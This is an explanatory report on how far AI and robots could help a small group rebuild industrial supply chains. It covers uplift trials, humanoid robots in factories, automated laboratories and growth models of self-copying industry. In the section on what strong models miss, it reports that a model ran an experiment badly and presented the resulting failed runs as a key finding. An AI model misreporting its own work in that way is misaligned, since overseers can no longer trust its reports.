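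Nearly all the AI in these experiments was old by December 2026:

| Test | AI used | Age in December 2026 | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Best models of mid-2025 | About 18 months | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI o1 | About 2 years | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | About 2½ years | Under 34.5% named a correct condition | No worse |
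| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 months | 181 minutes | 361 minutes |

The repeat of the robot test shows that models improved a great deal in that time. Newer models would probably do better in the laboratory too, mainly by giving fewer wrong answers and prompting users for missing information. It is harder to predict how much that would raise completion rates, because nobody knows how many of the people who got bad advice would have failed even with good advice.

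### What short trials with novices miss

A novice in the Boston trial had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, while five engineers working full-time for three years would have about 27,000 hours between them. The engineers would also be better at spotting bad advice and asking precise questions. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices. In customer service, by contrast, the best workers had little to gain. But an engineer trying to make a product for the first time seems more like the scientist than like someone repeating a familiar job.

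The share of individuals who succeed also understates what a group can do when its members can teach one another. If each person has a 5% chance of mastering a task, the chance that at least one of 50 people masters it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, and that person can then show the others. A completion rate that seems far too low for a lone amateur might therefore be good enough for a few hundred people, with or without AI.

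Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a small group. The laboratory had working equipment and a stocked storeroom, and the participants didn't have to maintain the equipment or replace the supplies. Eight weeks was also too short for many rare faults to appear. A breakdown that happens once every two years on average has only about a 7% chance of occurring in that time.

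Longer trials with experts would be hard to run. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Expert teams are also harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### Building a motor as a test

A trial that bore directly on supply chains could have small teams make an electric motor. Each team would consist of four people with no machining experience. They would have 12 weeks, a basic workshop, and a stock of steel sheet, metal bar, copper wire, insulating varnish and bearings. An induction motor would be a sensible choice because it needs no permanent magnets. To pass, the motor would have to deliver one kilowatt for 100 hours without overheating, which a test bench can measure objectively.

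One set of teams would have the best available AI, with cameras and earpieces, and another would have only the internet. A third set could consult an experienced motor builder by video. If the teams with AI did as well as those with the remote expert, but both were far slower than professional builders, the main obstacle would be the workers' lack of practice. If the teams with the remote expert did much better than those with AI, the problem would be the AI's help.

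The number of teams needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without AI. If AI raised success from 20% to 60%, 20 teams per group would be enough, so comparing two groups would take 160 people, about as many as in the Boston trial. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take 290 teams per group, which is probably impractical.

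Few teams might finish. If the job had four stages and each team had a 60% chance of completing each one, only about 13% of teams would complete all four. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing such tasks into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. A team that ruined its steel core would receive a good one and go on to the windings, so every team would provide evidence about every stage. The researchers also suggest adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples. In a workshop, a mislabelled grade of steel or a slightly crooked lathe would test whether the AI notices unreported problems.

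The groups would need equal practice, since people improve by repeating a task. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) controls for practice in a trial where 20 novices demonstrate tasks to a robot arm. Both groups use the same headset and give the same number of demonstrations, but only one group sees visual cues. The motor teams could also make a second motor without their AI, which would show how much they had learned.

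Later rounds could withhold bought bearings, then finished wire, and eventually require the teams to repair their own lathe. A few teams of engineers could continue for a year or more. That would be too few for a statistical test, but they could record every hour of work and everything they had to request from outside. Their records could replace some of Salotti's guesses about working hours. They would also help check the assumption in some growth models that AI direction could make human labour about ten times as productive.

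## AI and robots in factories and laboratories today

If robots could do the physical work, a small group would have far fewer people to train. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but most are arms that repeat a few motions at a fixed station. Somebody has to deliver each part in the right position and rebuild the station when the product changes. This works for a car plant that makes the same door all year, but a group that needs ten pumps this month and a gearbox the next would get more use out of a robot that can move between jobs.

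### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt at such a machine. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count as over 16,000, which brings the total for the first three quarters above 38,000. Nobody has an exact count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites first-half estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

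Few of these robots do industrial work. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that over 60% went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, and another 19% into guiding visitors and customers. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. In the count of 19,100, more than 70% of shipments are classed as industrial and commercial, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), but "commercial" could include robots used in shows and shops.

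The most detailed public record of factory use comes from Figure, a Californian company whose robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto welding fixtures, placing over 99% of them correctly. At 72 parts an hour, an error rate of just under 1% could mean seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other component because motors, wiring and cooling had to fit into a small space.

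Figure's robots have since been tried on another job at Spartanburg, moving components from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said they were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). An executive at the Chinese maker UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its factory humanoids were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. At 50%, the 4,000 robots that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 could do as much work per shift as about 2,000 people.

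Most other trials involve similar jobs. Mercedes is testing humanoids that sort and carry components. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes a trial in which robots take parts out of bins and arrange them in the order the assembly stations need. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, has robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, a logistics company, may take up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed. In most of these cases the robots fetch and sort, while people or older machines do the assembly.

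### Factories and plants that need few people

Some factories run with very few people and no humanoid robots. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots build other robots, and the lines can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. People still restock and repair the lines and change them over to new products. Fanuc also buys parts from suppliers that employ people.

Chip fabs have automated nearly all their internal transport. Carriers on overhead rails take wafers from one machine to the next, and software chooses the route. TSMC's Arizona site still had about 3,000 employees in 2025. Much of the remaining work is maintenance, such as opening a vacuum chamber, replacing worn parts and resealing it. In December 2024 Lam Research introduced a robot arm that can do some of these steps, but a technician has to wheel it to the machine and operate it.

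Chemical plants suit software control because pipes and pumps already handle the materials. In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting its valves by hand because conventional control software couldn't control the column well enough. The AI system kept the product within specification, and JSR adopted it permanently after about a year. It controlled only one column and couldn't do physical repairs, such as fixing a leaking pump.

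In all three industries, machines handle routine production better than they handle breakdowns. A group without trade would have more breakdowns than most factories do, because it would be running old equipment and making its own spare parts.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

A group would also have to rediscover know-how that nobody has written down, such as the missing data on how rare earths separate. Automated laboratories, often called self-driving laboratories, could speed this up. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

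In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started with. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still handled the chemicals and helped improve the procedures.

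These systems can also misidentify what they make. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray patterns. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with several colleagues, re-examined the patterns and argued that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials, partly because its analysis was unreliable.

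An automated laboratory could probably collect much of the missing rare earth data, because the experiments involve mixing and analysing small amounts of liquid. Learning to make industrial-quality magnets would be harder, because each attempt needs a furnace and a press, and a recipe that works for a few grams may fail for a hundred kilograms.

### Brains or bodies?

Roboticists disagree about whether robots are limited more by the software that interprets visual data and plans movements or by the body, especially the hands.

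Companies train humanoid robots mainly on videos of people and on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues that this training leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see what they are doing. If Brooks is right, no amount of video will be enough to teach robots dexterity, because video lacks the most important information.

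People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots in garment factories that have to separate two pieces of fabric. Gripping too hard distorts the cloth, and gripping too gently lets it slip. Many maintenance tasks also depend on feel, such as fitting a rubber seal or starting a nut on a fine thread.

However, there is also strong evidence that software is a large part of why robots are unreliable. In September 2026 Figure tested its robots on household jobs, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had never been in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version of the software trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Better training data alone therefore raised the success rate sixfold. Figure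 ran the test itself, though, and a robot that fails at 44% of household tasks is still far from dependable.

Remote control is another way to separate the two explanations, because if a person steering a robot can do a job, the robot's body must be good enough for it. In 2024 Stanford researchers built Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot with simple grippers and no touch sensors, for about $32,000. People steering it could cook shrimp, but after 20 demonstrations the robot succeeded on its own only 40% of the time.

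Robot software could improve quickly. The largest models for robot manipulation use about 1% as much computing power in training as frontier models in other fields, according to an Epoch AI finding cited by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The main shortage seems to be data, and every robot at work can collect more.

Both sides are probably right about different jobs. Today's robot hands seem good enough for moving boxes, loading machines and turning valves, and better software could make robots much more useful for those jobs. Brooks's argument is more convincing for repairs, where the robot has to work by feel in a cramped space. A small group could reduce this problem by designing equipment with large bolts and easy access, but not for machines it had bought or seized.

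Robots also wear out, and better software won't prevent that. Makers of humanoid robots rarely publish failure rates, but some of the robots' components have rated lifetimes. Harmonic Drive, a leading maker of precision gears, rates some of its standard models at 7,000 hours, meaning that nine in ten should last that long under full load. A robot that worked 20 hours a day would reach 7,000 hours in just under a year. If it had 12 such gears, the chance that all of them would last that long would be 0.9^12, or 28%. Lighter loads would make the gears last much longer, but thousands of robots would still need a regular supply of new ones.

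A humanoid is also often the wrong machine for the job. Ben Armstrong, who runs a research centre on industry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots that have arms and hands but no legs. A small group would have more reason than a carmaker to pay for robots that can do many different tasks, because the group would make many products in small amounts.

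### How fast robot output could rise

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly manufacturers could build robots if the software suddenly became good enough for most manual work. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. It also compares the parts needed for a fairly basic humanoid with the world's yearly output of each part.

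The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid robot typically needs 20 to 40 of them.

| Part | World output per year | Needed per robot | Humanoids per year if robots got all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 12 million | About 12 | 1,000,000 |
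| Torque sensors | – | – | 1,250,000 |
| Servo motors | – | – | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times the number made worldwide in 2025. In practice it would be lower because other industries also need reducers, and dexterous hands would lower it further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many reducers. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require a clean room.

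Factories are the other limit. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

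If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume ordinary human managers run the expansion and don't count any help from the robots themselves, so highly capable AI might do better. Cotra imagines millions of robots keeping AI systems running, and at those rates they would take only a few years to build.

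These estimates are for a world economy running at full capacity. A small group that needed 10,000 robots could buy them today, since that is about a quarter of what makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Keeping them running after trade stopped would be harder, because the group would need a stock of reducers, or the grinders, special steel and skills to make its own.

### How hobbyists rebuilt video games

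AI has recently made one kind of reverse engineering far easier, but in software, which has no mechanical parts to wear out. A video game is sold as machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. For years, volunteer teams have worked backwards from this code to recreate the source code that programmers wrote. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that hosted tools and tracked progress for these projects, announced it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had fallen apart.

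The volunteers use a method called matching decompilation. They write source code for one small piece of the game, compile it, and compare the result with the original machine code. If every byte matches, the piece is right. A computer can make the comparison in seconds, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds, without using materials or waiting for a person to judge each attempt.

A game's machine code completely determines how the game behaves, so the finished product contains everything needed to copy it. By contrast, the Soviet engineers who took apart a B-29 could measure its parts but couldn't see how the factory had treated the metal.

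The results were worse where there was no exact test. The site's administrator complained that people were using AI to rush out versions of games for other machines, and that many barely worked. They also said that AI needed guidance and code reviews to do the job well.

Some industrial tasks are close to this ideal, and others are very far from it. The table gives a rough judgement.

| Task | How to check an attempt | What a failed attempt uses up | Time per attempt |
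|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a game's code | Compare the bytes | Computing time | Seconds |
| Laying out a chip | Run design-checking software | Computing time | Hours |
| Programming a lathe to cut a shaft | Simulate the cut, then measure the shaft | A steel bar | Minutes |
| Controlling a distillation column | Read the sensors | Some spoiled product | Hours |
| Making an advanced chip | Test the finished chip | A wafer | About three months |
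| Hardening steel for bearings | Run the bearings until they fail | A batch of bearings | Months |

The same approach might help with industrial software. A group that owned one of the Fanuc controllers that Russian factories still prefer could try to rebuild the controller's program if it could read the code from the chip. If that worked, the group would still need the electronics, but it would no longer depend on the manufacturer to fix or adapt the software.

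### What strong models still miss

Most of the work of starting up a factory is less clearly defined than matching bytes. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's research and graded them against the standard Epoch sets for employees. None met the standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

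In an earlier round of the test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI system that made the same mistake in a magnet plant might blame the ore for a problem caused by a badly calibrated sensor, and spend weeks changing the wrong thing.

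Epoch's tasks are research and design work at a desk, so they are only a rough guide to engineering. The *Remote Labor Index*, a test based on real freelance projects, comes a little closer because it includes architecture and computer-aided design. Human judges decide whether the AI's work on each project is at least as good as the version a professional completed. When the test came out in late 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

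A small group could work around many of these failures because its members could review the AI's plans. Correcting a plan that meets 82% of the requirements may take much less time than writing one from scratch. The errors would matter more in a factory with no engineers to notice them.

### Which obstacle has shrunk most since 2024

Of the four obstacles to rebuilding a supply chain, lack of knowledge has shrunk the most. In 2024 no AI system could do much engineering work without close supervision. By late 2026 AI agents could complete some professional design projects, recover the source code of finished games and plan thousands of laboratory experiments. The knowledge they supply is mostly already written down, or comes from experiments that a machine can run and check. They have made much less progress with practical know-how, such as a furnace operator's.

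Robots have improved quickly, and makers shipped more than twice as many humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, though from a very small base. Most of these humanoids perform, greet visitors or collect data. Those in factories mainly move parts, and they work more slowly than people. No published evidence shows a fleet of robots maintaining itself, let alone maintaining a factory.

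Equipment and materials have changed little. Some robots have become much cheaper (a basic four-legged one now costs about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière), but presses, furnaces and fabs are as hard to obtain as before. The time needed has fallen mainly for design and for experiments that an automated laboratory can run. A robot factory in China still takes at least six months to build, and an advanced wafer still spends about three months in the fab.

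## What growth models say about a self-copying industrial base

A robot factory takes at least six months to build in China, but its robots could then help build the next one. Several researchers have recently used mathematics that economists developed by the 1940s to estimate how fast an industry without human workers could copy itself, and they find that its output could double about once a year. But their estimates are for whole economies, and a small group would start with a tiny part of one.

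### Two industries that copy themselves

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, which economists now call the von Neumann growth rate.

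Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel and machinery, and robots do all the work.

| | To make 1 tonne of steel a year | To make 1 machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.2 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes |
| Machines installed | 0.5 | 1 |

To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 200 tonnes of steel, with 160 going into the machines and 40 used by the steel mills themselves. It also needs 200 machines, half in the steel mills and half in the machine works. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 20 of the 100 new ones replace old ones and the other 80 add to the stock of 200, so the economy grows by 40% a year. With continuous growth at that rate, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years.

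With hundreds of industries, the same accounting becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists each industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up per unit of output, D the equipment it wears out and B the equipment it needs installed. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which these three uses take up everything that every industry makes.

An economy can grow this fast only if it has the right mix of industries. If 180 of the 200 machines were in steel mills, the machine works would make 20 new machines a year, only enough to replace those that wear out, so the economy would have plenty of steel but wouldn't grow. It could start growing by letting some steel mills run down and putting all its new machines into the machine works, but that takes time.

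### American industry without workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used official 2017 tables for 398 industries, along with records of their buildings and equipment. He assumed that machines can do every job and that no other technology improves. In the basic version, households consume nothing, so all output goes into growth.

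The model adds two industries to account for the cost of the machines that replace workers, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, doing the work of about four full-time employees. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

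The table shows how long the economy would take to double as Binder adds each complication.

| Doubling time in years | Today's working hours | Plants staffed day and night | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment takes time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
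| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on the doubling time because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's working hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. The result is similar outside the United States. In a simpler version of the model with free labour, most of the 18 rich countries that Binder checked could double in 1 to 1.8 years.

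In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today. Construction would rise from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

**Mining.** Miners dig the best ores first, so later metal takes more rock and more equipment. The average copper content of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. But if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 a year to 0.77, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the world's oil reserves. Running on solar panels and batteries instead would cut the growth rate to 0.45 a year, which means doubling every 18 months.

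These figures are more reassuring for a large country than for a small group. A group of a thousand people wouldn't exhaust any mineral, but it would need access to a deposit of each one it used, or to a substitute, and the model assumes that access.

**Construction delays.** By the time a factory opens, a fast-growing economy has already outgrown it. Suppose the growth rate would be a if equipment were ready at once, but everything takes τ years to come into use. The equipment that arrives today was started when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

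g = a × e^(−gτ)

If a is 0.79 and every delay is half a year, the growth rate g is about 0.59 per year, close to the 0.58 from Binder's full model. With two-year delays, g falls to 0.37 and the economy takes 1.9 years to double, compared with 0.9 years if there were no delays.

Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder expects robot crews to need only three to six months, and he counts half of that as delay, because the last materials go in just before the factory opens. A build time of three to six months seems possible for a plain factory building, since Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but it is much too short for today's chip industry. TSMC's first Arizona fab had a delay of about 21 months, counted the same way.

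### What 398 industries can hide

The American tables put all semiconductors into one industry, so they can't show whether a machine that only ASML makes would slow down the rest of the economy. Binder, posting as djbinder, told a reader that he didn't expect chips to be the bottleneck, since they are a small share of the economy's equipment and an economy can make up for slow production by building more capacity. But he said he hadn't looked into it in detail, and that a bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector".

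His answer makes sense for an economy that already has every kind of working machine and just needs more of them. It doesn't help a group that can't make an EUV mirror, even if the mirror would be a small share of its spending.

The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, although American factories buy many parts abroad. This assumes that the country could make those parts itself with the methods it already uses for similar goods. That may be roughly right for steel pipe, but it is wrong for sintered magnets, most of which come from China. The model's growth rate therefore applies to an economy that has already reached full closure, and the model doesn't show how an economy would get there.

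### Starting from today's economy

The United States today resembles the lopsided two-industry economy in having too few machines that make other machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to a faster-growing mix, using 71 broader industries and keeping household consumption at or above today's level.

Machinery and metals can double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy takes longest, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. With plants running day and night and realistic construction delays, energy output doubles in about four years, then again in a little over two more. Tearing down existing buildings and reusing the materials saves a few months at most. Much of what people could tear down is housing, which they still live in and which isn't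 much use for building factories.

Binder also offers a simpler model that is easier to apply to a group. Investors set up an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes. Its equipment is worth K and grows at rate g, and the investors add a share i of the old economy's output, Y, each year:

dK/dt = gK + iY

If the sector starts with nothing, then after t years it has

K = (iY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

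Let κ be the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. The sector matches the old economy when K = κY, and solving for the time gives

T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gκ ÷ i)

The United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings and equipment, including homes. Binder finds that if all of this went to the autonomous sector, output would double in about five years, and that if only 0.1% did, it would take about twelve. Rounded values of g = 0.6 and κ = 3 give similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

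So cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven or eight years. Because the share i appears inside a logarithm, each tenfold cut adds about the same number of years. If the model were right, even a company much smaller than today's largest could start the process and eventually overtake the rest of the economy.

### A group with only its own seed

A small group might have no outside investors and so have to grow from what it owned at the start. Its equipment after t years would be worth K₀ × e^(gt), where K₀ is the starting value and g is the continuous annual growth rate. At g = 0.56, the rate for today's working hours before accounting for delays, $1 billion of equipment would grow a thousandfold, to $1 trillion, in ln 1,000 ÷ 0.56, or about 12 years. After another six years, the group would have about $34 trillion of productive equipment, as much as the United States has.

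Construction delays and costlier mining stretch the thousandfold growth to 15 years. If instead robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, and nothing else slows growth, it takes 21 years. None of these times is long compared with the decades China took to catch up in jet engines.

But these calculations hold for a $1 billion seed only if a thousandth of an industry's equipment can do a thousandth of its work. In the fastest-growing mix, primary metals make up 6.7% of output and electronics 6.4%. If the group divided its equipment in the same proportions, it would have $67 million worth for making metals and $64 million worth for making all its electronics, from sensors to processors. Nucor's steel mill in Sedalia, Missouri, one of the smaller modern ones, cost about $250 million, and it makes steel from scrap, so it doesn't replace a mine or a blast furnace. TSMC's first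 chip factory in Japan cost $8.6 billion.

| Plant | Cost | Industry's share of output | Seed at which that share pays for one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steel mill | $250 million | 6.7% | $3.7 billion |
| Fab for 28 nm chips | $8.6 billion | 6.4% | $134 billion |

These seed estimates are rough because an industry's share of output isn't exactly its share of equipment. The estimate for chips is also too low, because a fab is only part of an electronics industry. Still, the estimates suggest that the model starts to apply at around the size of a national economy. A group with $1 billion could buy the steel mill by neglecting other things, but its industrial base would then be lopsided. The Sedalia mill can make about 345,000 tonnes a year, so it could make a year's supply for a thousand people, using steel at the American rate, in about eight hours.

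The group could build smaller plants instead, at a higher cost per tonne. Engineers often use a rule of thumb that the cost of a chemical plant rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. A plant a tenth of the normal size then costs a quarter as much, so each tonne of output ties up 2.5 times as much equipment. Applying this rule to the two-industry economy shows how quickly growth disappears:

| Size of plants | Equipment per unit of output | Growth per year |
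|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1× | 40% |
| 1/10 | 2.5× | 10% |
| 1/56 | 5× | 0% |
| 1/1,000 | 16× | −7% |

By this rule, an economy a thousandth of the normal size can't replace what wears out. That is only an illustration, because the rule is meant for much smaller changes in size and doesn't apply to everything. A lathe works equally well in a small workshop, and foundries can melt steel a tonne at a time. Small scale is the biggest problem for continuously running furnaces, chemical plants and chip fabs. A group could avoid some of this problem by using older methods, because American factories in the 1940s needed more workers but much less machinery for the same output. If robots were cheap, using more labour to save machinery would often be worthwhile.

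The tables also record what a working steel mill buys, but not the years of poor results that may come first, as they did at the Chinese plants that received Soviet machines but no training. For AI-run factories, this might be mostly a one-off delay, since the second plant of each kind could use the lessons from the first. But a group that had to master dozens of industries, some dependent on others, could face several such delays in a row before growth began.

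The seed formula counts everything the group buys only as extra equipment, so it can understate the effect of losing suppliers. By the formula, the group with $1 billion would reach $1 trillion in 10.5 years if it also bought $1 billion of equipment every year, and in 12.3 years without those purchases, so losing its suppliers at the start would delay it by less than two years. But the suppliers might be its only source of chips and bearings, and without those g would fall below zero as the old ones wore out.

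### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, start earlier, before robots can do everything. In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers. Robots then take over the physical work, and eventually very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

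In the first stage, AI also improves how whole factories run and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold, and a summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says it could happen within a few years. The estimate multiplies three factors:

- **Better workers, about 2×.** Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
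- **Better-run firms, about 3×.** Firms near the top of their industry are roughly three times as productive as the average firm.
- **More manual workers, about 2×.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work.

The first factor compares the average worker with someone three standard deviations better, about one worker in 700. AI would have to bring nearly everyone up to that level. In the customer-service study, the gain was about 15%. Better AI should achieve more, but no trial so far supports a claim nearly as big as doubling everyone's output in a foundry. The factors may also overlap, since good firms are good partly because they hire good workers and buy good machines.

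Equipment limits the gain too. Running every American plant every hour of the week raises the growth rate in Binder's free-labour model from 0.61 to 1.38, which implies slightly more than twice as much output from the same machines. However well the AI directed the workers, a tenfold increase would need faster processes, far less waste or a lot of new equipment.

The third factor doesn't apply to a small group, because everyone in it could already be doing physical work and it has no millions of office workers to reassign. That leaves a sixfold gain at most, so 1,000 people might do the work of 6,000. This would be very valuable, but it wouldn't give the group the industrial capacity of a country.

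In the second stage, robots and other machines make more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that value went into new equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less.

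The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, so one costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But manufacturers normally recover the cost of a factory over about ten years, and robot makers doubling their output every year would have to recover it much sooner. That raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI design work brings it back down to about one year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

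The agreement with Binder's calculation is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, which is essentially the von Neumann calculation with only one industry. With only one industry, that method treats a dollar of biscuits the same as a dollar of machine tools. Both estimates also assume that robots can do everything a person can do in a factory, which they can't yet.

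After that, they expect growth to speed up. Products generally get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and if robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar think this would happen after every one to five doublings, and that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. They argue that such fast doubling is possible because small things, such as fruit flies, can copy themselves quickly. If machines that small could build everything industry needs, minimum efficient scale would matter much less to a small group, but no such machines exist.

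### Can part of the economy break away?

All these growth rates assume that the automated part of the economy can grow without waiting for the rest. Critics often begin with a simple limit. If machines do a share s of all tasks at no cost, and people still have to do the others in the usual proportions, output can rise at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating half of all tasks only doubles output, and automating 95% multiplies it by 20.

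People who think part of the economy could grow much faster than the rest reply that this argument assumes all sectors have to grow together. They think mines, steel mills, machine shops and motor factories could grow tenfold without ten times as much maize or as many lawyers. Something similar happened in the Industrial Revolution, when factories grew much faster than farms. The automated part would buy the few things it couldn't make, such as chips, from the rest of the economy.

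The objection to this is that industries are so interconnected. Almost everything is within about three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, and the industries that make those buy from most of the others. To be self-sufficient, the automated part would have to make nearly all these basic goods itself, at globally competitive prices. By then it would be about as large as a big country's economy and contain most of the same industries.

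Supporters of the idea accept that a self-copying industrial base would have to make a long list of products, but they think the list is much shorter than today's because most factories make things for consumers. Engineers could also redesign products to avoid tasks that are hard to automate. In electric cars, for instance, rigid metal strips can replace some of the flexible cables, which robots struggle to handle.

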